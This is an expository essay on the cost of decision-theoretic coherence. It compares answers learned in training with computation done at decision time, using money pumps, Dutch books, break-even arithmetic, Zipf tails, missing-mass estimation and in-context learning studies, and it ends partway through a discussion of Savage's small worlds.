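# Coherence Learned in Training and Coherence Computed at Decision Time: The Problem of Unprecedented Decisions

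## What it means to pay for coherence in advance

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when all its beliefs and choices are consistent with one probability function and one utility function. The probability function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each event the agent has a view about. The utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A coherent agent ranks its options by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, and it need not do this arithmetic itself, as long as its choices match the results.

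Making an agent's decisions coherent takes work. A designer can train the agent beforehand until its decisions fit together, which takes a lot of computation once but leaves little for each later decision. Computer scientists call this amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading one large cost over many years. Alternatively, the agent can work out each decision when it arrives, which takes more computation every time. Training seems worthwhile when the same kinds of decision keep coming back. But an agent in an open-ended and changing world may face many of its decisions only once, and then the benefit of training is much less clear.

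### Two incoherent agents

The standard example of incoherent preferences is a person whom a trader can drain of money. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a case set in 1955. A job candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because he values the higher rank more than the extra $500. For the same reason, he prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. Yet he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The candidate pays to move from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full. He has lost $60 and holds the contract he started with, and the dean can repeat the cycle. No utility function fits these preferences, because the full professorship would need a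 higher utility than itself.

A candidate who knows the whole sequence in advance can escape this version by stopping after the first swap, but the dean can rearrange the offers so that foresight leads the candidate to pay. Suppose the dean first asks for a small fee to leave the full professorship in place and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that at the last offer he would take the assistant post over the full professorship, so at the offer before it he would take the associate post over the assistant one. Refusing the fee therefore means ending up as associate professor, and he would rather pay to keep the full professorship he already has.

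Beliefs can fail in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent who gives probability 0.51 to an event and 0.51 to its negation. The agent will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay exactly $1, so the agent loses 2 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book can be made against a finite set of stated probabilities exactly when some probability distribution agrees with all of them.

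The theorem gives a practical test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen language models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. One set of answers gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and the two ranges combined 0.8167, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who split a dollar's stake equally among the three bets would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did. The test does not measure accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is still coherent.

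### Why coherence costs computation

A probability of 0.51 is incoherent only in relation to other answers, and the conflict may involve many more than two. In *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, Finger (2019) gives the example of a doctor who supposes that a disease appears only in patients with at least two of three genes, while studies find each gene in 60 percent of patients. The doctor's supposition requires patients to have at least two of the genes on average, but the studies imply an average of 1.8. Finger writes the doctor's position as six statements, three giving the frequency of each gene and three saying that at least one gene in each pair is present. If any one is removed, the other five are coherent, so checking only five would miss the conflict.

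The general problem grows quickly, because n yes-or-no propositions allow 2^n possible worlds. That is about a million for 20 propositions and a 31-digit number for 100. A list of probabilities is coherent if some distribution over those worlds produces all of them. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the list grows. A coherent list of k probabilities always has a short proof, a distribution that uses at most k + 1 of the worlds, but the difficulty lies in finding it. Limited checks take much less computation. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that the work grows at a manageable rate if one looks only for conflicts among groups of statements up to some small fixed size. Such a check can miss conflicts that involve larger groups, as the doctor's mistake shows.

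An agent can avoid comparing its answers with one another if it derives them all from one probability distribution and one utility function. Two answers correctly calculated from the same distribution cannot conflict. But the agent then has to do the calculation, and full coherence would require an unbounded amount of it. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a fully coherent distribution must already give probability one to the output of every computation that eventually halts, including those that need far too many resources to run. So every real agent is only partly coherent and has to decide how much more computation greater coherence is worth.

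### Three responses to a decision

An agent facing a decision can use an answer it learned in training, compute a new one, or answer with little computation and tolerate whatever incoherence results. Recent work on language models includes an example of each.

Dragonevskiy trained small language models against an opponent that looks for profitable bets. This cut the profit available from betting on questions and their negations by a factor of about a hundred. Half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until he added a training term that rewarded calibration. A larger model showed near-zero incoherence but was also almost totally confident on most questions, so some of its apparent coherence is overconfidence.

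*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster that computes coherence at decision time, using a small OpenAI model from that year. Given a question, it generates logically related questions, gets the model's answers to all of them, and adjusts those answers to make them more consistent. This made the forecasts more consistent on the relation being repaired, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other relations. Some inconsistency can remain even on the repaired relation. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing the first question against its paraphrase gives about 0.55, and repairing the paraphrase against the next one gives about 0.65, so the two still disagree. Further rounds narrow the gap, but each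 one multiplies the number of model queries.

Tolerating incoherence can be sensible. In Andrews and Sarkar's simplest test, the most coherent model would have lost about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked, and few users would pay for much computation to save that. The least coherent would have lost about 20 cents. The loss also depends on how many connected questions an agent faces, because adding an event to the test can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly to questions about each one separately, the guaranteed profit rose by more than the most coherent model's average in the simplest test.

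### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a distinction that closely fits the choice between training and fresh computation. A direct optimizer runs a new search for the best response to each situation, as a planning program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer searches once, during training, for parameters that make a function's outputs match good answers across a whole set of examples. From then on it only evaluates the function, and each evaluation takes little computation, however much the training required.

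Millidge argued that direct and amortized optimizers behave very differently in new situations. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do something wholly unlike anything it has done before, because only its objective connects its next action to its earlier ones. A direct chess program needs the rules and a lot of computing time. An amortized one must first see millions of games, and how it handles an unfamiliar position depends on how well its learned function generalizes beyond those games. Millidge thought current neural networks almost certainly could not generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training. He thought more computation would not fix this, because it would only bring the learned function closer to a perfect summary of its data.

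Readers objected that real systems combine learning in training with search at decision time. A language model that writes out its reasoning reads its own earlier steps as input, so a learned function ends up doing something close to search. Programmers can also wrap an explicit search around a learned model, and a large network might search internally without being designed to. Millidge had already conceded much of this. He expected advanced systems to be hybrids, and noted that programs which plan almost always use learned estimates to guide the planning. One reader's example shows what remains of the distinction. A developer with a model that scores answers can generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, or can train the answering system against the same scores until its first attempt usually does well. Both methods have the same objective and differ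 only in whether the optimization happens when a question is asked or earlier, in training.

Neither kind of optimizer is automatically coherent. A direct optimizer that cuts its searches short at different points can give conflicting answers even though every search has the same objective, while an amortized optimizer is only as coherent as its training made it.

### The argument

The case against relying on payment in advance has three premises and a conclusion.

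1. An agent recovers the cost of advance computation only by reusing the result.
2. Open-ended and changing environments supply mostly new decisions.
3. A new decision gets no benefit from stored answers.
4. So in such environments coherence needs fresh computation at each decision, and an agent that does not pay for it must tolerate incoherence.

A close relative of this argument appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on when training will produce a system that itself searches for good actions. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training supplies P bits, the world contains N kinds of situation that each demand a completely different policy, and it takes f(x) bits of training to produce a system that can do x bits of optimization for itself when it acts. The remaining training has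 to spread over all N situations, so the total optimization behind each one is

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Raising x by one bit adds one bit in every situation, but the extra training this requires uses bits that would otherwise go to tuning, and that loss is divided among the N kinds of situation. If the extra training uses 50 bits and there are 10 kinds of situation, each loses 5 bits of tuning to gain 1. With 1,000 kinds, each loses only 0.05 bits for the same gain. A greater variety of situations therefore favours computation at decision time, most of all where nearly every situation is, in the paper's phrase, "completely novel".

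This is a toy model, as the paper states, and it concerns performance, while the argument concerns coherence. In Andrews and Sarkar's comparison, the models' incoherence varied by a factor of about 100, but their Brier scores (the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but a trained system could handle a new question about as well as its rivals and still contradict itself far more often.

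Training in advance is worthwhile only if its results are reused. This is close to arithmetic, and a short formula gives the number of repetitions at which training breaks even. Counting how many decisions are new is harder. A bank never makes the same loan decision twice if it counts each applicant as a separate type of decision, but it makes the same decision all day if it counts all loan applications as one type. The learned-optimization paper acknowledges the same vagueness in N. The argument needs categories narrow enough that most decisions are new, but wide enough that stored answers don't carry over from one category to the next.

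### The objection that procedures recur

An unprecedented decision may still call for a familiar procedure. Someone who has learned long multiplication can use it to multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, and the hours spent learning it help every time. If agents can learn methods for reaching coherent decisions in the same way, then new decisions do benefit from training, and premise 3 is false.

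The toy model relies on something like this. In a footnote, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* justifies leaving N out of f(x) by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. The system learns how to search during training and then uses that one ability in all N kinds of situation.

People reuse parts of old answers too. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, note that people rarely face exactly the same question twice but often face related ones. They asked 146 people to judge which officers in a military hierarchy would defect, given what others had done. One question contained a simpler one as a step. When people answered the simpler question first, their answers to it helped to predict their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When they answered it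 afterwards, the correlation was not significant. In a second experiment, people were also faster if they had done the simpler question first. When people reuse a stored step, however, any error in it passes into the new answer.

Language models seem to acquire procedures as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents most influenced two models' answers. The answers to factual questions often appeared in those documents, but the answers to simple mathematical problems usually did not. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers instead demonstrated a method, and the same document often influenced many problems of one kind. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) explicitly stored 32 million short procedures cut from records of earlier reasoning,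 and let models look up relevant ones while working on new problems in mathematics, science and coding. At the larger of two compute limits, accuracy was 19.5 percent higher than for the same models without the store, and 8.9 percent higher than for models that used equal computation without it.

These results count heavily against the claim that new decisions gain nothing from earlier work. They count less against the conclusion, because Wu and colleagues' models still sampled up to 30 attempts at each problem. A stored procedure makes fresh computation more productive, but it still has to be run. The experiment also didn't measure whether answers to different problems fit together. Dragonevskiy's training is more direct evidence on that point, because the gain in coherence carried over to a way of phrasing negations that the models had never trained on, though part of the gain remained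 tied to the familiar wording. Learned coherence can therefore extend somewhat beyond what was trained. Seven cases can test both the argument and the objection by examining how far it extends and how much computation it still requires at decision time. They range from the statistician Leonard Savage's idea of planning a whole life in a single decision to programs that go on learning after their training ends.

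## How often a decision must recur before training for it pays

The number of times a decision must recur before training saves more resources than it uses depends on how much the training uses, how much it saves each time, and how decisions divide into types.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that an agent has T decisions ahead of it, and that each belongs to a particular type with probability p. The agent can expect the type to come up T·p times. Training for it costs C. Each use of the training costs a further c, which includes the work of finding the right stored answer and any loss from incoherence that the training failed to remove. Without training, the agent can compute a coherent answer each time at a cost of d, or tolerate incoherence at an expected loss of L. It will take the cheaper option, which costs min(d, L). Each use of the training therefore saves min(d, L) − c, and the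 agent should train for the type only if

T·p·(min(d, L) − c) > C.

The break-even count, the number of times a type of decision must come up before training pays, is the training cost C divided by the saving per use. Suppose training costs $1,000, a trained answer costs 0.1 cents and a fresh one costs 1 cent. If incoherence would be expensive, training saves 0.9 cents per use and breaks even after about 111,000 uses. If incoherence costs only 0.2 cents, which is what Andrews and Sarkar's most coherent model stood to lose per dollar staked, an untrained agent would accept that loss rather than pay for a fresh answer. Training then saves only 0.1 cents per use and breaks even after a million uses. If the loss from incoherence, L, is smaller than the cost of a trained answer, c, training never breaks even.

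Statisticians already train neural networks to estimate the unknown quantities in a statistical model, instead of calculating each estimate afresh. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) report in their review, *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, that one common kind takes between a few minutes and a few hours to train and is then typically at least a hundred times faster than a fresh calculation. One of their examples is a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light a day, from which scientists estimate the carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose that training takes three hours, a fresh estimate takes one second and the network takes a hundredth of a second. The network will have saved as much time as its training took after about 10,900 measurements, which the satellite takes in 16 minutes. At one estimate a year, reaching that point would take about 10,900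 years.

The same review reports that training the language model BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 72 Australian households use in a year. If each answer saved the energy it takes to boil a cup of water, roughly 0.025 kilowatt-hours, it would take about 17 million answers to save as much energy as the training used. That is far more than one person would ever ask for, but not many for a popular service. The calculation treats everything BLOOM writes as one type of decision, and the result would be very different if each subject needed its own training.

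An agent may not know p in advance, but it can limit its losses by counting how often each type of decision comes up and training only when a type reaches its break-even count. If the type stops coming up before then, the agent has used as few resources as it could have. If the type continues, the agent has used exactly C more than necessary, so its total is at most twice what it would have needed with perfect foresight. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who rents until the rent adds up to the price of a pair of skis. The agent doesn't need to forecast which decisions will recur, but it must recognise a recurrence when one happens.

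### The long tail

Types of decision that are each rare can together make up a large share of all decisions. The Zipf distribution is a standard way to describe such a long tail. It makes the probability of the r-th most common type proportional to r^−a, so a larger exponent a concentrates decisions in fewer types. If the number of types is unlimited, the most common type accounts for 61 percent of decisions at a = 2 and 9 percent at a = 1.1.

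To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training for one type of decision uses 1,000 units of resources and saves 1 unit each time that type occurs. With a million decisions ahead, training saves more than it uses if the type's probability is above 0.001. With 100 million ahead, perhaps because a hundred agents share one trained system, a probability above 0.00001 is enough.

| Exponent a | Decisions ahead | Types worth training for | Share of decisions outside those types |
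|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 24 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 100 million | 246 | 0.25% |
| 1.1 | 1 million | 62 | 62% |
| 1.1 | 100 million | about 4,100 | 41% |

At a = 2, making 100 times as many decisions cuts the uncovered share to a tenth, but at a = 1.1 it cuts the share by only about a third. Halving the uncovered share takes about 4 times as many decisions at a = 2 and about 2,000 times as many at a = 1.1. Reducing it to 1 percent at a = 1.1 would take about 6 × 10^25 decisions, which no agent will ever make. Exponents this low occur in natural languages, where word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1 (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022), though decisions may follow a different pattern.

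A type of decision can recur often and still not be worth training for. At a = 1.1, the 63rd most common type would come up about 990 times in a million decisions, which is too few to justify the training. The argument's second premise, that open-ended environments supply mostly new decisions, is therefore stronger than its conclusion requires. It would be enough if most decisions belonged to types that recur too rarely to be worth training for. Even with a long tail, some training is worthwhile. Training for the 62 most common types takes 62,000 units of computation and saves about 375,000. The agent should train for these types but expect most of its decisions to fall outside them.

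Coverage is lower for coherence than for single decisions, because coherence is a relation among several decisions. If 38 percent of decisions are covered, two independent decisions are both covered only 14 percent of the time. A group of six, the size of the conflict in Finger's example of the doctor and the three genes, is fully covered about 0.3 percent of the time. At a = 2, that figure would be 86 percent.

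Even two covered decisions can conflict if the agent trained for each separately. Suppose each kind of pair needed its own training, again requiring 1,000 units, and the agent would face a million pairs. At a = 1.1, only 19 kinds of pair, making up about 5 percent of all pairs, would recur often enough to justify that training. An agent can avoid training for each kind of pair by learning one probability distribution and deriving both answers from it, but that training must cover much more than a pair of decisions.

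Independence is a pessimistic assumption here. Connected decisions often arise together, as questions about three genes do during one medical visit, and an agent that has trained for one has probably trained for the others. If so, training would cover both decisions for 14 to 38 percent of pairs.

### Estimating how often new types appear

An agent can estimate how often it will meet a new type of decision, even though it cannot list the types it has never met. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this problem to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. They wanted to estimate the unseen mass, usually called the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared. Biologists now use it to judge how many more genomes they must sequence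 to account for a given share of genetic variation.

The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the chance that the next decision will be of a new type, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of decisions seen. If a loan officer has made 1,000 decisions and 90 types came up exactly once, the estimate is 90/1,000, or 9 percent. The method works because each of those 90 decisions has a type that doesn't appear among the other 999, so it would have been new if it had come last. If the next decision comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being new should be about the same.

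The estimate is good when the unseen mass is large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of decisions seen. The unseen mass also stays close to its average. By a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the chance that it exceeds that average by 10 percentage points or more after 1,000 decisions is at most e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. A small unseen mass is harder to estimate accurately, because an error of one percentage point may then be an error by a factor of ten. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator achieves a small relative error for every possible distribution, however many observations it uses. An agent that has seen no type exactly once gets an estimate of zero, even though new types may still occur.

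In the Zipf illustration, the probability that the next decision after a million is of a new type is about 0.07 percent at a = 2 and 32 percent at a = 1.1. So in the long-tailed case (a = 1.1), about half of the decisions not covered by training would be of a new type, and the other half would be of types seen before but too rare to justify training.

All of this assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. Drift and clustered repeats both violate that assumption. If an agent meets each new type three times in a row and then never again, then after any complete run of three it has seen no type exactly once. It therefore estimates the unseen mass at zero, although a third of its decisions are of a new type. Chan and colleagues point out that words and objects in natural data tend to cluster in this way.

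The estimate also depends on how the agent classifies decisions. A bank gets an estimate of 100 percent if it treats every applicant as a separate type, and zero from the same records if it treats all loan applications as one type.

### Training a system to search

The break-even rule takes fresh computation as an ability the agent already has. In the toy model from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, learning to search competes with learning answers for the same budget of P bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. With N kinds of situation, and f(x) bits of training needed for a system that does x bits of optimization when it acts, the paper assumes that training arrives at the x that maximizes

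(P − f(x)) / N + x,

where f(x) cannot exceed P. The first term is the tuning that each situation receives.

The best x is the point at which one more bit of search would take N more bits of training. Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search takes more training than the last. The best x is then N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, x is 5. Learning to search uses 25 bits of the budget, and the remaining 75 give each situation 7.5 bits of tuning, for a total of 12.5 bits per situation. Either tuning or search alone would give 10. At N = 20 the best x reaches 10, which takes the whole budget, and the total stays at 10 for any larger N. With 1,000 kinds of situation, tuning alone would give each a tenth of a bit.

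The model gives every kind of situation equal weight because training in it maximizes the minimum level of performance. An agent that cares about its average performance can do better by tuning for common situations. In the extreme case, it puts all its tuning into the most common kind, which has probability p₁, and the average total is p₁(P − f(x)) + x. Here 1/p₁ replaces N. For the Zipf distribution with a = 1.1, 1/p₁ is about 10.6, so the best x is about 5.3, even though there are infinitely many kinds of situation. At a = 2, the best x is only about 0.8. Variety therefore favours search much less when most of it lies in rare situations.

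### What happens when situations have something in common

The assumption that does most of the work is that each of the N kinds of situation requires a completely distinct policy. Suppose instead that a share s of all tuning helps in every situation, while the rest helps in only one. The total becomes

s(P − f(x)) + (1 − s)(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the middle term vanishes, leaving the first. With s = 0.1 and the same P and f as before, the agent maximizes 0.1(100 − x²) + x. The best x falls back from 10 to 5, and the total is 12.5, the same as with 10 distinct kinds of situation. In general, an unlimited variety of situations is equivalent to at most 1/s distinct kinds. If half of all tuning helps everywhere (s = 0.5), the best x is 1. All effort goes into search only if 5 percent or less of tuning helps everywhere.

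A reader commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, objected that more tasks can raise the return on shared training, because the tasks don't need separate policies. The reader's example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that performs many tasks with a single policy of predicting the next word.

Another reader objected to the assumption that f(x) is independent of N, because useful search depends on knowledge of the domain. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-complete in general, but fast methods exist for formulas whose clauses each have two terms. A system that needs a different shortcut for each kind of situation has to learn them all. A co-author conceded that f must depend somewhat on the environment and defended only rough independence.

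The concession could matter a great deal. Suppose the effort of learning to search rises in proportion to N, so that f is x² at N = 10 and ten times that at N = 100. The best x then stays at 5 until there are 40 kinds of situation, and falls to 1 by the time there are 1,000. Variety would hurt learned search just as it hurts tuning. The case for fresh computation therefore also relies on shared structure, because it needs a search method that works in every situation. It is inconsistent to assume that situations have nothing in common when estimating the effort of storing answers, but a great deal in common when estimating the effort of learning to search.

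A third difficulty is that search generalizes well only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. In an unprecedented situation, it may be wrong about any of these. If it is wrong about the consequences, it can search efficiently but choose the wrong action. Its choices may still be coherent, since they can all fit a single false probability function, but computing them at decision time will not have made it successful.

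Some tasks reward search alone. A participant in the same discussion proposed a game in which a player starts with a random string, adds the letter A or B on each of ten turns, and after each turn runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. No known pattern connects the letters to the result, so experience of earlier games does not help, while a program that tries sequences needs two attempts on average to find a winning one. The shared part s is about as close to zero here as possible. The reader who had argued that learned rules of thumb could replace search agreed about this game and restricted the claim to realistic tasks, but could not define them.

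### The price of searching at decision time

The 2019 model includes a penalty for learning to search but none for searching. Yet a simple search needs about 2^x trials to achieve x bits of optimization, or about a thousand trials for 10 bits and a million for 20. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that limited computing power must cap x.

The 2022 forum essay *inner search processes are not compute efficient* criticizes search that a neural network learns to carry out internally. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each answer, and whatever it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better learned policy. The essay grants that a search procedure often has a much shorter description than the policy it replaces, but argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, works within a fixed budget of computation and favours short descriptions too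 weakly to make up for the loss. It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities for a policy to learn, such as randomly generated mazes.

If each bit of search in the worked example takes half a bit away from the quality of everything else the system computes, the best x is N/4 instead of N/2, and effort goes entirely into search only from N = 40. With a tenth of tuning shared and a very large N, the best x drops from 5 to 2.5. A moderate loss of quality elsewhere therefore delays the shift towards search but doesn't prevent it. If each bit of search takes away a full bit elsewhere, search isn't worthwhile at any N. The essay's argument applies less to systems whose designers let them use more computation on harder questions, because search then adds to the budget instead of dividing it. In that case, the term d in the break-even rule accounts for the extra computation.

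A 2021 follow-up, *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization*, mentions another argument against the advantage of search. Training might become efficient enough to produce finely tuned algorithms for each domain from few examples, which amounts to a larger P. If P rises from 100 to 10,000 in the worked example, all effort goes into search only once N reaches 200. With 20 kinds of situation, the best x is still 10, but each kind now also receives 495 bits of tuning, so search contributes very little of the total. If situations share nothing, tuning still runs out at some N for any fixed P, but better training raises that N.

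### How wide to draw a type

Neither formula specifies what counts as one kind of decision. A footnote to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes two environments. One always has the same broad features but completely random details. The other has two distinct categories of situation, with little variation within each. The footnote says it is unclear which has the larger N, and suggests holding variety constant at every level except one. This gives meaning to the claim that an environment has become more varied, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a real environment has an N of 10 or 1,000. In the worked example, that is the difference between an even mixture of methods and pure search.

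The break-even rule at least shows why the choice matters. In the Zipf illustration with a = 1.1, each of the thousand or so types around the 4,000th rank comes up about 10 times in a million decisions. Training for one of them would take 1,000 units and save only 10, so an agent that considered the types one at a time would train for none of them. Together, however, they come up about 10,000 times. If a single course of training for all of them took 5,000 units and fit each a little less well, saving 0.8 units per use instead of 1, it would save 8,000 units, which is more than it took.

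Widening a type raises p, but it usually also raises C, and it may raise c because the trained answers fit less closely. If training for m types together takes m times the resources of training for one, merging them has no advantage and does not undermine the argument's third premise. If it takes less, rare and even unprecedented decisions can benefit from training done for other decisions. The width of a type is therefore partly the agent's choice, and the best width depends on how much structure the decisions share.

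### What networks learn as tasks multiply

Experiments on in-context learning in transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, show how broad a trained system's types of decision are when no designer defines them. In-context learning means working out a new rule from examples in the input, without any change to the network's stored parameters. The network acquires this procedure in training and carries it out afresh at each decision.

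Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. The network could recall a label it had stored during training or, in many cases, find it among the labelled examples. As the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and each became rarer, the networks got better at using examples to label characters they had not seen in training, and worse at recalling stored labels. Increasing the number to 12,800 strengthened both effects. Even with many characters, the networks learned to use the examples only if characters tended to repeat within an input.

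They then varied the Zipf exponent. When all characters were equally common, the networks used the examples and stored no labels. With a strong skew, the networks stored the labels of common characters and lost the ability to learn from examples. At an exponent of 1, they both stored common labels and learned from examples well. They did not store the labels of rare characters at any exponent. This result is close to the break-even rule, under which common types are stored separately and one procedure handles all the rest. Each rare character came up too seldom to be worth storing, but rare characters as a group came up so often that a procedure for handling them was worth training.

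Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found something very like a break-even rule inside training. One of their tasks was to estimate the mixture of balls in an urn from a series of draws. They compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, while the generalizing predictor allows for any urn from the underlying distribution. Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the first and those trained on many like the second. According to their theory, memorizing wins when

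γ·n^(1−α)·ΔL > ΔK.

Here n is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is, and α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The left side is a benefit that accumulates with training, and the right side is a one-time penalty for complexity that the network must overcome. With three fitted constants, the theory matched the networks' behaviour very closely in all three settings the researchers tested.

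The theory also implies that repetition can damage a general procedure. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the transformers first learned to handle new tasks, but as training continued on the same tasks, they lost that ability and memorized the training tasks instead. Wider networks, which can store more, memorized more readily. The amount of training needed to reach this switch increased more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

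Researchers disagree about whether enough variety can prevent the switch to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, although their theory allows the switching time to become infinite under some conditions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and varied the number of rules that generated the sequences. They found two thresholds. Below the lower one, the network memorized the rules and failed on new ones. Between the two, it generalized for a while and later memorized. The period of generalization grew so steeply as the number of rules approached the upper threshold that they expect it to last indefinitely beyond that point. There, the network seems unable to store any of the rules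 reliably. However, a network that generalizes needs a longer sequence to predict well than one that has memorized the rules, which only has to recognize which rule is in force.

The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the sharp change from memorizing to generalizing persists when the training tasks share structure, and that it comes at the same level of diversity whatever tasks the network is tested on. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies how similar the training tasks are. Its tasks correspond to directions on a sphere, and the training tasks all lie in a cap around one pole. Networks trained on a narrow cap failed on tasks near the opposite pole. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole, they succeeded there too,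 although training included no tasks from outside the cap. A smaller number of dissimilar decisions may thus prepare an agent for more than a thousand similar ones would.

The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and they measured the accuracy of predictions, so they don't show whether a network's answers to different questions fit together. But they are evidence against treating each unfamiliar task as a type of its own, because the networks that did best on unfamiliar tasks were those trained on more tasks than they could store.

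### Assumptions that favour each side

Training in advance does better if:

- a few types make up most decisions, as in a Zipf distribution with an exponent well above 1;
- many agents or users share the same training, so that T is large;
- a good part of what the agent learns for one type helps with the others, and the training decisions are varied enough to bring it out;
- decisions that have to fit together come from the same types or arrive in clusters;
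- the distribution stays the same for long enough to reach the break-even count.

Fresh computation, or tolerance of incoherence where that is cheaper, does better if:

- the tail is long enough that rare types make up a large share of decisions even when T is very large;
- the unseen mass stays high after many decisions;
- each type needs its own policy, while one method of search works for all of them;
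- decisions that have to fit together combine rare types independently of one another;
- the distribution changes before training has repaid its cost.

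## Savage's plan for a whole life

An agent that kept widening its types of decision would end up with only one, the decision how to live, and after making it would never need to make another. Savage (1972) built a theory of rational choice around this idealization in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. The person in his theory chooses one policy that covers every contingency, so all later choices are parts of a single choice. Savage also called the idea "utterly ridiculous" for real people to carry out.

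### How a life becomes one decision

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage calls each option an act, which he defines as a function that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Breaking the egg into the bowl produces a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten.

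A cook who doesn't know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet can include that uncertainty in the description of the states, which makes four states instead of two. If a ruined omelet would raise the question of what to have for breakfast, the cook can replace the act of breaking the egg into the bowl with two acts, one that includes having toast if the omelet is ruined and one that includes going to a restaurant instead. A chain of decisions of any length can become a choice among plans in this way.

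Savage summed up planning a whole life in advance with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought that no human being could come anywhere near drawing up a plan for a whole life. He wrote that people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, even after cutting the possibilities down to the narrowest reasonable limits. They can instead wait until they face a decision and then look carefully at a few possibilities. Savage called such a simplified situation a small world.

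### What a small world leaves out

A small world treats some uncertain things as settled. In Savage's example, Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats the enjoyment from each option as certain, even though the convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm part of the country, and either car would be a mistake if someone in his family fell ill. Each consequence in the small world is therefore a gamble in the larger one, which Savage called the grand world.

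Savage proved that this simplification can distort a person's apparent probabilities even when the choices inside the small world satisfy all his postulates. Take a small world with two prizes, a better one h and a worse one g. The choices in it will reveal a probability for an event B of

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

P(B) is the event's probability in the grand world. E(h − g) is the average advantage of the better prize, and E(h − g | B) is that average if B happens. Q equals P only if the average advantage is the same whether or not B happens.

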